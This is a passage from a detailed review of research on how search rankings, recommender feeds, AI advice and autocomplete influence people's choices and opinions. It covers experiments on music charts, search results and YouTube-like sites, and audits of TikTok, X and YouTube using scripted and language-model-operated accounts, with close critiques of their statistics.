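The comparison between the grid and the sorted chart is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each version, because people were not randomly assigned to either. Recruitment changed between the two, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%, though Salganik and colleagues do not believe this mattered much. The median visitor also played only one song and downloaded none. Influence may be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it and friends can talk to each other.

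In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the MusicLab data, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only which songs visitors tried. After hearing a song, visitors relied on their own taste to decide whether to download it. The chart therefore influenced downloads mainly through exposure, as on the page with two equally good posts, and could do so without changing what anyone liked. However, a single visit to a website would not reveal a slow change in taste.

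Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of a false chart in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they inverted the order of popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart did not fully reproduce itself. The false information also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. That fall makes sense if charts mainly decide what people try, because more visitors spent their time on songs they turned out not to want.

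The recovery of the best songs fits Van de Rijt's argument in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Even if many people choose whatever is most popular, a substantial number may choose what is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives later people a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. Whether this happens depends on the size of the quality difference relative to the advantage of being ahead. In the two-post example, a post had to be more than twice as appealing to escape the lower slot. MusicLab's visitors could scroll through all 48 songs, which probably made escape easier than in a feed that never shows most of its candidates.

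### Search results and undecided voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked whether the order of search results could change votes. In a 2015 paper, they reported five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and called the result the search engine manipulation effect.

Participants read short introductions to the candidates and said how they would vote. They then used a mock search engine and said again how they would vote. Everyone in a study could open the same real web pages, but Epstein and Robertson randomly varied the order. One group saw the pages most favourable to candidate A at the top and those most favourable to candidate B at the bottom, and another group saw the reverse. In the American studies, a control group saw pages favouring A alternate with pages favouring B.

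The American participants chose between two Australian politicians whom hardly any of them knew. The Indian participants chose among three candidates in a real upcoming election. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that these figures greatly exaggerate the effect. They come from a measure called vote manipulation power, or VMP, which adds up the results of all the groups that saw a biased order:

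VMP = (votes for the favoured candidates after the search − votes before) / votes before

In the first experiment, candidate A rose from 8 votes to 22 among the 34 people who saw the order favouring A, and candidate B rose from 23 to 24 among the 34 who saw the order favouring B. Together the favoured candidates went from 31 votes to 46, so VMP was 15/31, or 48%. But the net shift was only 15 of the 68 people, or 22%.

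The gap arises because the formula divides by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate. With two evenly matched candidates, they are about half the participants, so VMP is about twice the share of people who moved. With three, it is about three times that share, and in a hypothetical example from Zweig it reaches 110%. The doubled figure is useful in an even two-candidate race because each voter who changes sides moves the winning margin by two votes. But Epstein and Robertson also used VMP to describe how many undecided voters a ranking can sway, and it overstates that number.

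The share of people who moved gives a clearer comparison. In the online American study, 25% of the group shown the order favouring A moved to A, and 13% of the group shown the order favouring B moved to B, an average of 19%. The control group also moved 6% towards A, presumably because the pages made A look better in any order. Averaging removes this drift, since it raises the figure for A in one group and lowers the figure for B in the other by the same amount. In India, the favoured candidates gained 29, 16 and 32 votes in groups of 709, 688 and 753 people, a total of 77 votes among 2,150 people, or 3.6%.

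The effect was about five times as large among people choosing between strangers as among people who knew the candidates and would soon vote. Prior knowledge is the obvious explanation, though other differences between the studies, such as the number of candidates, could account for part of the gap. Zweig notes that someone with no stake in a decision will respond to almost any information. She still considers a shift of 2% to 4% important in close elections.

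The higher Indian figures come from parts of the sample. VMP for the whole sample was 10.6%. It rose to 19.8% after Epstein and Robertson excluded people who had initially supported the favoured candidate and then abandoned that candidate, on the assumption that a search engine could identify such people and not show them the biased order. The 80% figure came from one of many overlapping demographic subgroups, and when researchers check enough small groups, some will show large shifts by chance.

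Epstein went much further in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (2016), writing that experiments suggested Google had already been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. Experiments of this kind measure the effect of a deliberately one-sided ranking within minutes, on participants who have no other source. They cannot establish his claim because they do not show that Google's results were ranked this way, or how much of the shift would survive weeks of campaigning, news and arguments at home.

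### Replications by the same group

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the procedure on subjects other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans and excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic. Participants had up to 15 minutes to look through 30 pages about one of three topics. The number who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

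These percentages are inflated by the same choice of base as VMP. In the experiment on artificial intelligence (AI), supporters of the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 among 246 people, a net shift of 12.6% of participants. On an 11-point scale, the order that put criticism of AI first moved people 1.6 points towards the critical view, while the order that put praise first moved people only 0.37 points the other way.

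Epstein and Li ran two of the three experiments in March 2016, eight years before they were published in 2024. Participants in 2016 rated their familiarity with arguments for and against AI at 3.1 out of 10, and the same order of results might have much less effect on people who now use AI every day. Epstein also led the original work, so the experiments show that his method gives consistent results when his own group uses it, but they are not an independent check.

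The same group's *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* found a VMP of 44.1% among 208 people who saw an ordinary biased list. Another 213 people also saw an answer box, and their VMP was 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. A direct answer may therefore lead people to check less without making them noticeably easier to persuade.

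Recognising the bias did not clearly protect participants from it. In the online American study of 2015, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. But participants were not randomly assigned to recognise it. Those who did may have read more of the one-sided pages, which would explain both the recognition and the larger shift.

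Epstein's group has also tried to answer the complaint that its experiments involve only a single search. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, published in 2025, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* gives one possible reason why people trust the top of the list so much. Most searches are for simple facts, and the highest result usually has the correct answer. People learn from this to trust high positions, and may keep doing so when a question has no single correct answer.

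### Choosing videos from a slanted list

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found much less movement when people chose political videos for themselves. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants picked the next from four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. The researchers recruited 8,883 Americans for the four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

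Three of the experiments tested "filter bubbles", in which a system keeps offering material similar to what someone has already watched. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a balanced system, which offered two videos from each side, or a slanted one, which offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes, and answered questions about their opinions a week before and immediately afterwards.

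The slanted system raised the liberal share of chosen videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted system. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier.

Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between the systems. All but two of the differences were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where the slanted system made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The slanted system had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective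 polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other.

The treatment was mild. If people pick at random from the slanted list, the chance that their first choice comes from the same side as the starting video is 75%. Because the list follows whichever video came last, the chance falls to 62.5% for the second choice and to about 56% and 53% for the last two. The average over the four choices is 62%, against 50% under the balanced system, which amounts to a difference of about half a video per person. Even if the videos were persuasive, half a video would be unlikely to change many opinions.

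The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, showing 1,032 participants fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. To test the "rabbit hole", in which a system offers increasingly extreme material, Liu and colleagues randomly varied whether the videos became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Increasing the extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates did move modestly towards the side whose videos they watched, which suggests that the questions could detect persuasion.

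These results count against the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises its users in general. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of use, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Pavlak (2025), in *YouTube's Algorithm and its Effect on Political Polarization*, quotes Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, as saying "We can rule out modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term". Guess adds that conclusions about longer periods might require assumptions about how quickly persuasion wears off.

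The experiments also left out most of the feedback loop. Recommendations depended on the last video participants watched but not on their longer history, no model was retrained on their choices, and the supply of videos stayed the same. In real YouTube data, Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations, but this finding applies only to recommendations made without a personal history.

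The search experiments and the YouTube-like experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because they tested different situations. Epstein's group mostly chose people without firm views and compared a list that began with one side's best material with a list that began with the other's. Liu and colleagues chose familiar political issues, let people follow their own preferences, and compared a three-to-one mix with an even one. A ranking can therefore strongly influence someone looking up an unfamiliar name but have very little effect on the same person's opinion of gun control.

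### How a model turns a small bias into a larger one

In both sets of experiments, the researchers set the system's bias in advance. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot instead let a model learn its bias from people, then tested whether other people learned it from the model. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

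In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. More than half of this small excess came from the first quarter of their trials.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-classifying neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of 300 new groups of faces as "more sad". The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers, so the exaggeration came from how it used the human answers.

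An extreme case explains why. Suppose the faces are so hard to read that people's answers are random, except that 53% of them are "more sad". A model that copied this proportion, also at random, would agree with the human answers only 50.2% of the time:

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.502

A model that always answered "more sad" would match 53% of the training answers. Training rewards agreement with those answers, so it favours a model that always gives the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot tested this case, the network classified every group as more sad. When they instead created the same small bias by switching 3% of the correct answers, the network's bias stayed at 3%. The model exaggerates a bias when the human answers contain little other information, much as a site that sorts by clicks gives the top slot to a post that leads by one click.

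Next, 50 new people judged faces with advice from the network. Before the network was introduced, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in people's initial answers. The share of these that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People had learned the network's bias and were applying it to faces before they received any advice on them.

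### Would another person's advice do the same?

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version of the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 people saw the original participants' answers and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original group. Another 50 people received the second group's answers as advice and did not become more biased.

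This comparison changed two things at once, since the network gave more biased advice and people knew it was a machine. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more conditions, again with 50 people each, in which they mislabelled the adviser.

| Real adviser | Label participants saw | Own answers "more sad", first to last block | Switched when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
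| Network | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant change, average 51.5% | 11% |

When people disagreed with the adviser, the label affected whether they changed their answer more than the adviser's true identity did. They switched about a third of the time if they believed the adviser was an AI, whether or not it was. The bias they learned over time depended on both the label and the advice. People picked up some bias from human answers labelled as AI, but the largest change came when the adviser was the network and they knew it.

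In all four conditions, people's average bias stayed below their adviser's. The network had therefore exaggerated the bias, and people had adopted part of it. For the bias to keep growing, someone would have to train a new network on the new answers and repeat the cycle. Glickman and Sharot's experiment ran this cycle once, so it shows that each step can happen but not how far a bias would grow over many rounds. Participants also made an unusually vague judgement, with half a second to look at 12 faces and no personal stake in the answer.

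A different task tested whether people learn from good advice as readily as from bad. 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs in varying order: one was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large errors in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the program's, so they could not copy it.

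With the biased program, participants' average error towards the right rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, so they took on less than a tenth of its bias in 30 trials. In a follow-up, 50 people who used only the biased program for five blocks of trials reached an average error of 5.0 points in that direction. With the accurate program, the average size of people's errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to where participants had started, the two programs influenced them equally, but they believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. People's willingness to learn makes accurate advice useful and biased advice harmful, and someone who feels unaffected by a biased adviser may be wrong.

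Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men, far above the share of white men in that job in the United States or Britain. They then showed 100 people six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing any generated images and significantly more often afterwards. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change.

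This result shows that the images had an effect, but not that the effect depended on a machine having made them. Stock photographs with the same proportions might have done the same. The practical difference is scale, since one popular generator can supply similar images to a very large number of advertisements, presentations and websites.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

An assistant that suggests text can influence people while they are putting an opinion into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions as they typed, from an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad.

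Five hundred independent judges then assessed the posts. People who had used an assistant were more likely to have written in favour of its position. They also moved towards that position in a survey afterwards, which they answered without the assistant. The survey result matters because people might accept a suggestion to finish sooner, without believing it. However, some of them may have answered the survey to be consistent with what they had just written.

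Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested other societal issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people in two experiments. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Similar arguments had a weaker effect on participants who read them as fixed text, so the arguments alone do not fully explain the change. Receiving them as suggestions while writing seems to add to the effect.

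In the same experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers varied the warning itself, unlike in the observation that people who noticed biased search results moved further. They tested only brief notices attached to a single writing task, and measured attitudes soon after it. People who had used an assistant for months and had caught it slanting their text several times might respond differently.

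## Audits with invented accounts

Researchers can test the ranking a platform really uses, rather than one they designed for a laboratory, by creating accounts, controlling everything those accounts do, and recording what the platform shows them. These sock-puppet audits usually start with accounts that have no history. Software trains the accounts on chosen material, for example by having half of them watch videos by Democrats and the other half videos by Republicans. It then takes every account through its feed by the same rule, such as watching each video for ten seconds, and records what appears. If the accounts differ only in their training, a difference between the two groups' feeds that is too large to be chance must be the platform's response to that training.

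Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with real users, because people who watch different videos also differ in age, friends and interests. But an invented account has no friends or long history of use, doesn't get bored, and has no opinions that a video could change. Audits therefore measure only exposure, and only for the behaviour that the researchers programmed.

The way auditors train their accounts can affect whether they detect personalisation. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) had accounts passively watch many partisan videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation. They then had 20 new accounts search by name for partisan channels, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watch ten videos a day from each of five channels for three days. Afterwards, 17 of the 20 feeds leaned in the intended political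 direction. A team that stopped after the pilot might have reported that TikTok does not personalise political content.

Yan and Wu then compared the comments that these 17 accounts and five untrained ones saw under 65 neutral videos about the 2024 American election. On average, more than 92% of the comments shown to either account in a pair were shown to both, but the order differed strongly on a quarter of the videos. TikTok's website fits only five or six comments on a screen, so the order affects what people read.

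### How quickly a feed responds

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) measured how quickly a user's history changes a feed. The researchers gave bots different interests and had them engage with TikTok's For You feed. Videos that matched a bot's interest became much more common, typically within the first 200 videos, or a little over an hour at 20 seconds a video. This happened for every interest tested, though the strength and timing of the effect varied.

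The feeds kept some variety, but the more TikTok amplified an interest, the more sharply hashtag diversity fell. Some of this fall would happen even if the system chose videos on other subjects as broadly as before. If fishing videos go from 10 in every 100 to 60, for example, fishing hashtags repeat more often, and all other subjects share 40 places instead of 90.

These bots also kept watching videos on the same subject, whereas a person might skip the fifth fishing video in a row and give the system a different signal. The figure of 200 videos therefore shows how fast the feed can respond to consistent behaviour, and many people's feeds may narrow more slowly.

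A larger TikTok audit suggests that TikTok's response to a preference fades when an account stops expressing it. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained accounts on political videos, then had them watch up to ten seconds of each video TikTok recommended. The share of political videos jumped after the training and then declined, but it stayed well above the level for untrained accounts.

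### What 11.5% and 7.5% mean

Ibrahim and colleagues created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, from 30 April 2024 until just after the presidential election. They used phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each week, they trained nine accounts on up to 400 videos from Democratic channels and nine on up to 400 from Republican channels, playing each video for a minute. The other three accounts, in Georgia, received no training. After a day's pause, the trained accounts watched ten recommended videos an hour for most of a week. Because of suspensions, lost connections and other failures, only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, and these contained 284,093 recommendations.

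Three language models then judged from transcripts whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked a party. Only 26% of the recommendations had an English transcript, and the models classified 7,767 different videos as partisan. Students who labelled a sample of videos without transcripts found fewer political ones but a similar partisan mix among them.

A co-partisan video supports the party an account was trained on or attacks the other party, and a cross-partisan video does the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-trained accounts (11.8% in their results section), while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content.

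The article does not say whether these are relative increases or percentage points, but its overall measure of skew settles the question. Each account gets a score, which is the Republican-aligned share of its political videos minus the Democratic-aligned share. On an even-handed platform, the two groups would have scores of equal size and opposite sign, which add up to zero. Otherwise the sum is:

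skew = (co-partisan share for Republican accounts − co-partisan share for Democratic accounts) + (cross-partisan share for Democratic accounts − cross-partisan share for Republican accounts)

If the two figures are percentage points, they add up to 0.118 + 0.075 = 0.193, which agrees with the skew of about 0.2 that the article reports. Relative increases would not add up this way, so the figures are percentage points of the political videos, which were a minority of what the accounts saw.

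*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the preprint of the same audit, breaks the political videos down by state. Adding up its categories gives these shares:

| Accounts | Co-partisan | Cross-partisan | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Democratic | 39.7% | 17.3% | 43.0% |
| Georgia, Republican | 58.7% | 7.7% | 33.6% |
| New York, Democratic | 37.0% | 16.4% | 46.7% |
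| New York, Republican | 51.6% | 9.1% | 39.3% |
| Texas, Democratic | 34.2% | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| Texas, Republican | 57.4% | 7.7% | 34.9% |

The co-partisan gaps here are 15 to 23 points, larger than the headline figure, probably because they are calculated from pooled shares, which give more weight to accounts that received many political videos. The direction is the same in every state. About half of each gap comes from neutral videos, which Democratic accounts received more often.

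The rest of the gap comes mainly from videos attacking the other party. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% of political videos for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones. But anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts were shown, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos among Republican accounts.

Both groups' feeds also became more partisan as the election approached. In New York, the average score of Republican accounts rose from 0.12 in May to 0.38 in October, while the average for Democratic accounts fell from 0.03 to −0.20. Each account lasted only a week, so no account's own history can explain a change over five months. People may have been posting different videos, other users may have been reacting differently, or TikTok may have changed its ranking, but the audit's data are not enough to separate these explanations.

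### Engagement, supply and training

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok feeds leaned Republican simply because Republican videos attracted more engagement. They simulated dozens of feeds in which a video's chance of being picked depended on likes, comments, follower counts and similar measures. All were much less Republican-leaning than the real feeds, and many leaned Democratic. However, the simulations drew only on videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, so they do not show what feeds based on engagement alone would have contained if they had drawn on everything on the platform.

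Ibrahim and colleagues also used only public measures, whereas TikTok knows how long people watch. They calculated that a hidden measure could explain the skew only if it favoured Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as a combined score of comments, likes, shares and plays does. The preprint puts the gap on the combined score at only 0.021 on a normalised scale, so a hidden gap of about 0.2 would be enough. The same table lists a gap of 0.16, in the Democrats' favour, for whether the account is verified. A difference in watch time large enough to explain the skew is therefore possible, though nobody outside TikTok can check.

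Ibrahim and colleagues checked a sample of comments to see whether Democrats often argue under Republican videos, which could have led TikTok's algorithm to show them more of those videos. They did not find this pattern. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those under Democratic-aligned videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican-aligned videos, a difference that could be due to chance. Comments do not capture all engagement, however, since people can also watch an infuriating video to the end without commenting.

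The supply of videos is harder to rule out as an explanation. The preprint identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones. Among the 50 largest on each side, the median Republican channel had 1.2 million followers and the median Democratic channel 709,000. But the researchers found these channels through the recommendations the accounts received, so the count may partly reflect the ranking it is supposed to explain.

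Of the videos with transcripts that untrained accounts in Georgia saw, only 3.8% were political. Of the political videos, 24% were Republican-aligned and 7% Democratic-aligned. Training cannot explain this difference. A larger or more popular supply of Republican videos would explain it just as well as a ranking that favoured them.

Ibrahim and colleagues matched the Democratic and Republican channels used to train the accounts by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok might give viewers of office holders more news and viewers of independent creators more partisan commentary, whatever their party. This could explain some of the extra neutral videos in Democratic accounts' feeds.

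Attacks on Democrats are also all labeled Republican-aligned, even when they come from the left. Of the 357 partisan videos about Israel and Gaza in the preprint, 239 were anti-Democratic and only 17 were pro-Republican. Some of the anti-Democratic videos may have come from left-wing critics of the Biden administration. If so, a Democratic account that received those videos was not seeing the other party's material.

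The audit gives good evidence that the two kinds of account had unequal feeds, but much weaker evidence of why. It gives no evidence that anyone at TikTok intended the difference, since a system that only maximised predicted watch time could produce it. The *Nature* article acknowledges that the data cannot determine the mechanism, which is more careful wording than the preprint's "Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm".

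Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. This only weakly supports the audit's finding about exposure, because the sample was not representative and real users' feeds also depend on their own choices. The audit did not measure whether such feeds change opinions, which would require randomised experiments.

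### Language models as invented users

Audits with scripted accounts often vary the profile and the behavior together. Suppose one bot registers as a 60-year-old man and reads conservative posts, while another registers as a 25-year-old woman and reads liberal ones. If their feeds differ, auditors can't tell whether the platform responded to the profile or to the reading.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* by having a language model operate each account on X. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American political views. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post together with the persona's description, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

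Each persona ran 80 accounts. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 each changed one thing that X could observe or infer: location, through the internet address; age, through the birth date; or gender, through the display name. For each persona, the effect of a signal is then:

effect = average outcome with the changed profile − average outcome with the matching profile

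The accounts could still act differently once their feeds diverged. But GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so only the profile could cause systematic differences between the groups.

The 1,120 accounts used X from 5 to 28 November 2024 and recorded more than 200,000 exposures. They divided their sessions equally between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Morosini and colleagues calculated amplification as:

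amplification = (share of posts in For You / share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

For example, if toxic posts made up 2% of the Following feed and 3% of For You, amplification would be 50%, although the feeds would differ by only one post in a hundred.

The For You feed amplified political, toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall. Right-leaning posts became more common for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas, while left-leaning posts became less common for right-leaning personas.

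These results reflect the whole change from the chronological feed to For You, including the addition of posts from accounts the user does not follow. X's recommendations also shaped the chronological feed, since each agent chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested.

The comparison by ideology also depends on how GPT-4o portrays a conservative or a progressive. Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's own biases cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This holds for the tests of age, gender and location, but not for comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning personas, which behave differently by design. The study still has an advantage over studies of real users because its personas' politics were set before they used X. Researchers usually infer real people's politics from what they read and like, which earlier recommendations have already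 influenced.

In Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, changing a profile's age, gender or location had almost no effect on average across personas. This average may hide opposite effects. For example, an older profile might bring more political posts to one persona and fewer to another. The audit found about twice as many significant effects for individual personas as chance would produce, so about half of them are probably false alarms. It is therefore better evidence that X's response to demographic signals varies between personas than that any particular effect is real.

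### What YouTube offers and what people choose

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. YouTube recommended videos that matched partisan accounts' politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew stronger as they followed successive recommendations. A growing share of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, again mostly for right-leaning accounts, although the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology. Both findings can hold because a channel can spread conspiracy theories without being further left or right.

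*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) is an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the TikTok election audit. They trained 360 YouTube accounts, in six groups from far left to far right, and concluded that the system leaned left. They found the opposite leaning on TikTok, so their general approach does not seem to produce a Republican skew wherever they apply it.

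A bot that always follows recommendations shows what YouTube offers, but not what a person would have watched without them. Liu and colleagues note that the feedback loop makes YouTube's influence hard to separate from the user's own preferences in real viewing. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with bots that first repeated what a real user had watched. One bot then continued with the user's actual choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

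On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the users they had copied. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan lean after about 30 videos.

This finding is compatible with a drift towards congenial videos. Suppose that 60% of what a committed conservative watches is conservative, compared with 40% of the videos recommended to them and 5% of those recommended to a new account. Comparing the person's recommendations with the new account's would show that YouTube personalises strongly, while comparing them with what the person chooses to watch would show that YouTube moderates those choices. The second comparison is a more direct test of whether the recommender makes people's viewing more partisan,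 although past recommendations may have contributed to the 60%.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the counterfactual bots as evidence that people's choices often matter more than the algorithm. They argue that these choices matter less on TikTok because viewers have little control over which video comes next.

### Counting accounts, videos or hours

Sock-puppet audits collect many videos from few accounts. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 217,064 different videos from about 200 accounts. The videos in one account's feed all follow from the same history, so they are not independent tests of the account's training. A statistical test that treats them as independent will make its result look far more certain than it is.

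*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Hazem Ibrahim is also the first author of the TikTok election audit. The newer study tested the claim that TikTok quietly hides one side of an argument. Every hour, it recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts, without using sock puppets.

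An analysis that treated every hourly record as independent found a difference in views per follower between the two sides of the Israel–Palestine conflict, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the side made no difference. Using one figure per account instead gave a p-value of 0.81, which is no evidence of a difference.

The standard correction for repeated measurements shows where the certainty came from:

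design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of records per video, about 184 for the videos on the chosen topics. ρ measures how closely records of the same video resemble each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ibrahim and Girmay found a ρ of 0.98, because a video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two. The design effect is therefore about 180, so the 173,050 hourly records contain as much information as about 960 independent videos. The videos came from a few dozen accounts.

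They also assigned the sides to accounts at random 3,000 times, so that no real difference could exist. A correct test should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. The test on accounts gave one 4% of the time, and the test on hourly records gave one 95% of the time.

Counting each account once, however, leaves a small sample that can miss a real difference. With 25 accounts, the Israel–Palestine comparison could rule out a gap large enough for an account on one side to outperform an account on the other about three times out of four, but not smaller gaps. Averaging over an account's videos could also hide a penalty that TikTok applied only to certain posts.

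The main result of the TikTok election audit holds up fairly well against this objection. Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole accounts, and their regressions allowed for recommendations being similar within an account and within a week. Some of their tests on attack videos counted individual videos, which overstates the certainty, but a regression with the same allowance also singled out anti-Democratic videos. However, all the training used the same dozen channels per party, and adding more accounts trained on those channels would not show what happens with others. Morosini and colleagues faced a similar limit. They calculated their uncertainty about amplification by resampling whole personas, and they had only 14.

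Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits and had to put considerable effort into adapting their methods. They found that one-off audit results often hold only in the short term, because both the algorithm and the videos on the platform change. TikTok also strengthened its bot detection after 11 November 2024. This ended Ibrahim and colleagues' data collection within a week of the election, so they could not check whether the skew outlasted the campaign.

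## Records of what real users see and what people post

An invented account has no values of its own, so an audit that uses one cannot show whether a feed gives people what they care about. Researchers can study this with volunteers who install a browser extension that copies their feeds, and who answer questions about themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. (The first author is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments.)

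### What X promotes and what its users value

Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance. The extension recorded their algorithmic For You feed and their Following feed, and a language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed. Epstein and colleagues then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post by an account the participant followed would reach the For You feed. Limiting the analysis to followed accounts separates X's selection from the participant's choice of accounts, but it leaves out the For You feed's posts from strangers.

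X promoted posts that expressed tradition, the security of society and obedience to rules, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had found that engagement-based feeds favour individualistic values. Epstein and colleagues also found this overall, but when they used finer categories, they found that X promoted one group of individualistic values, openness to change, and demoted another, self-enhancement.

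To compare X's choices with each person's values, the researchers used the Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is 19, and d is the difference between a value's place in the participant's own ranking and its place in the ranking by amplification. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. By a standard approximation, the correlation can be converted into the share of all pairs of values that both rankings put in the same order:

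| Compared with users' own values | Average correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
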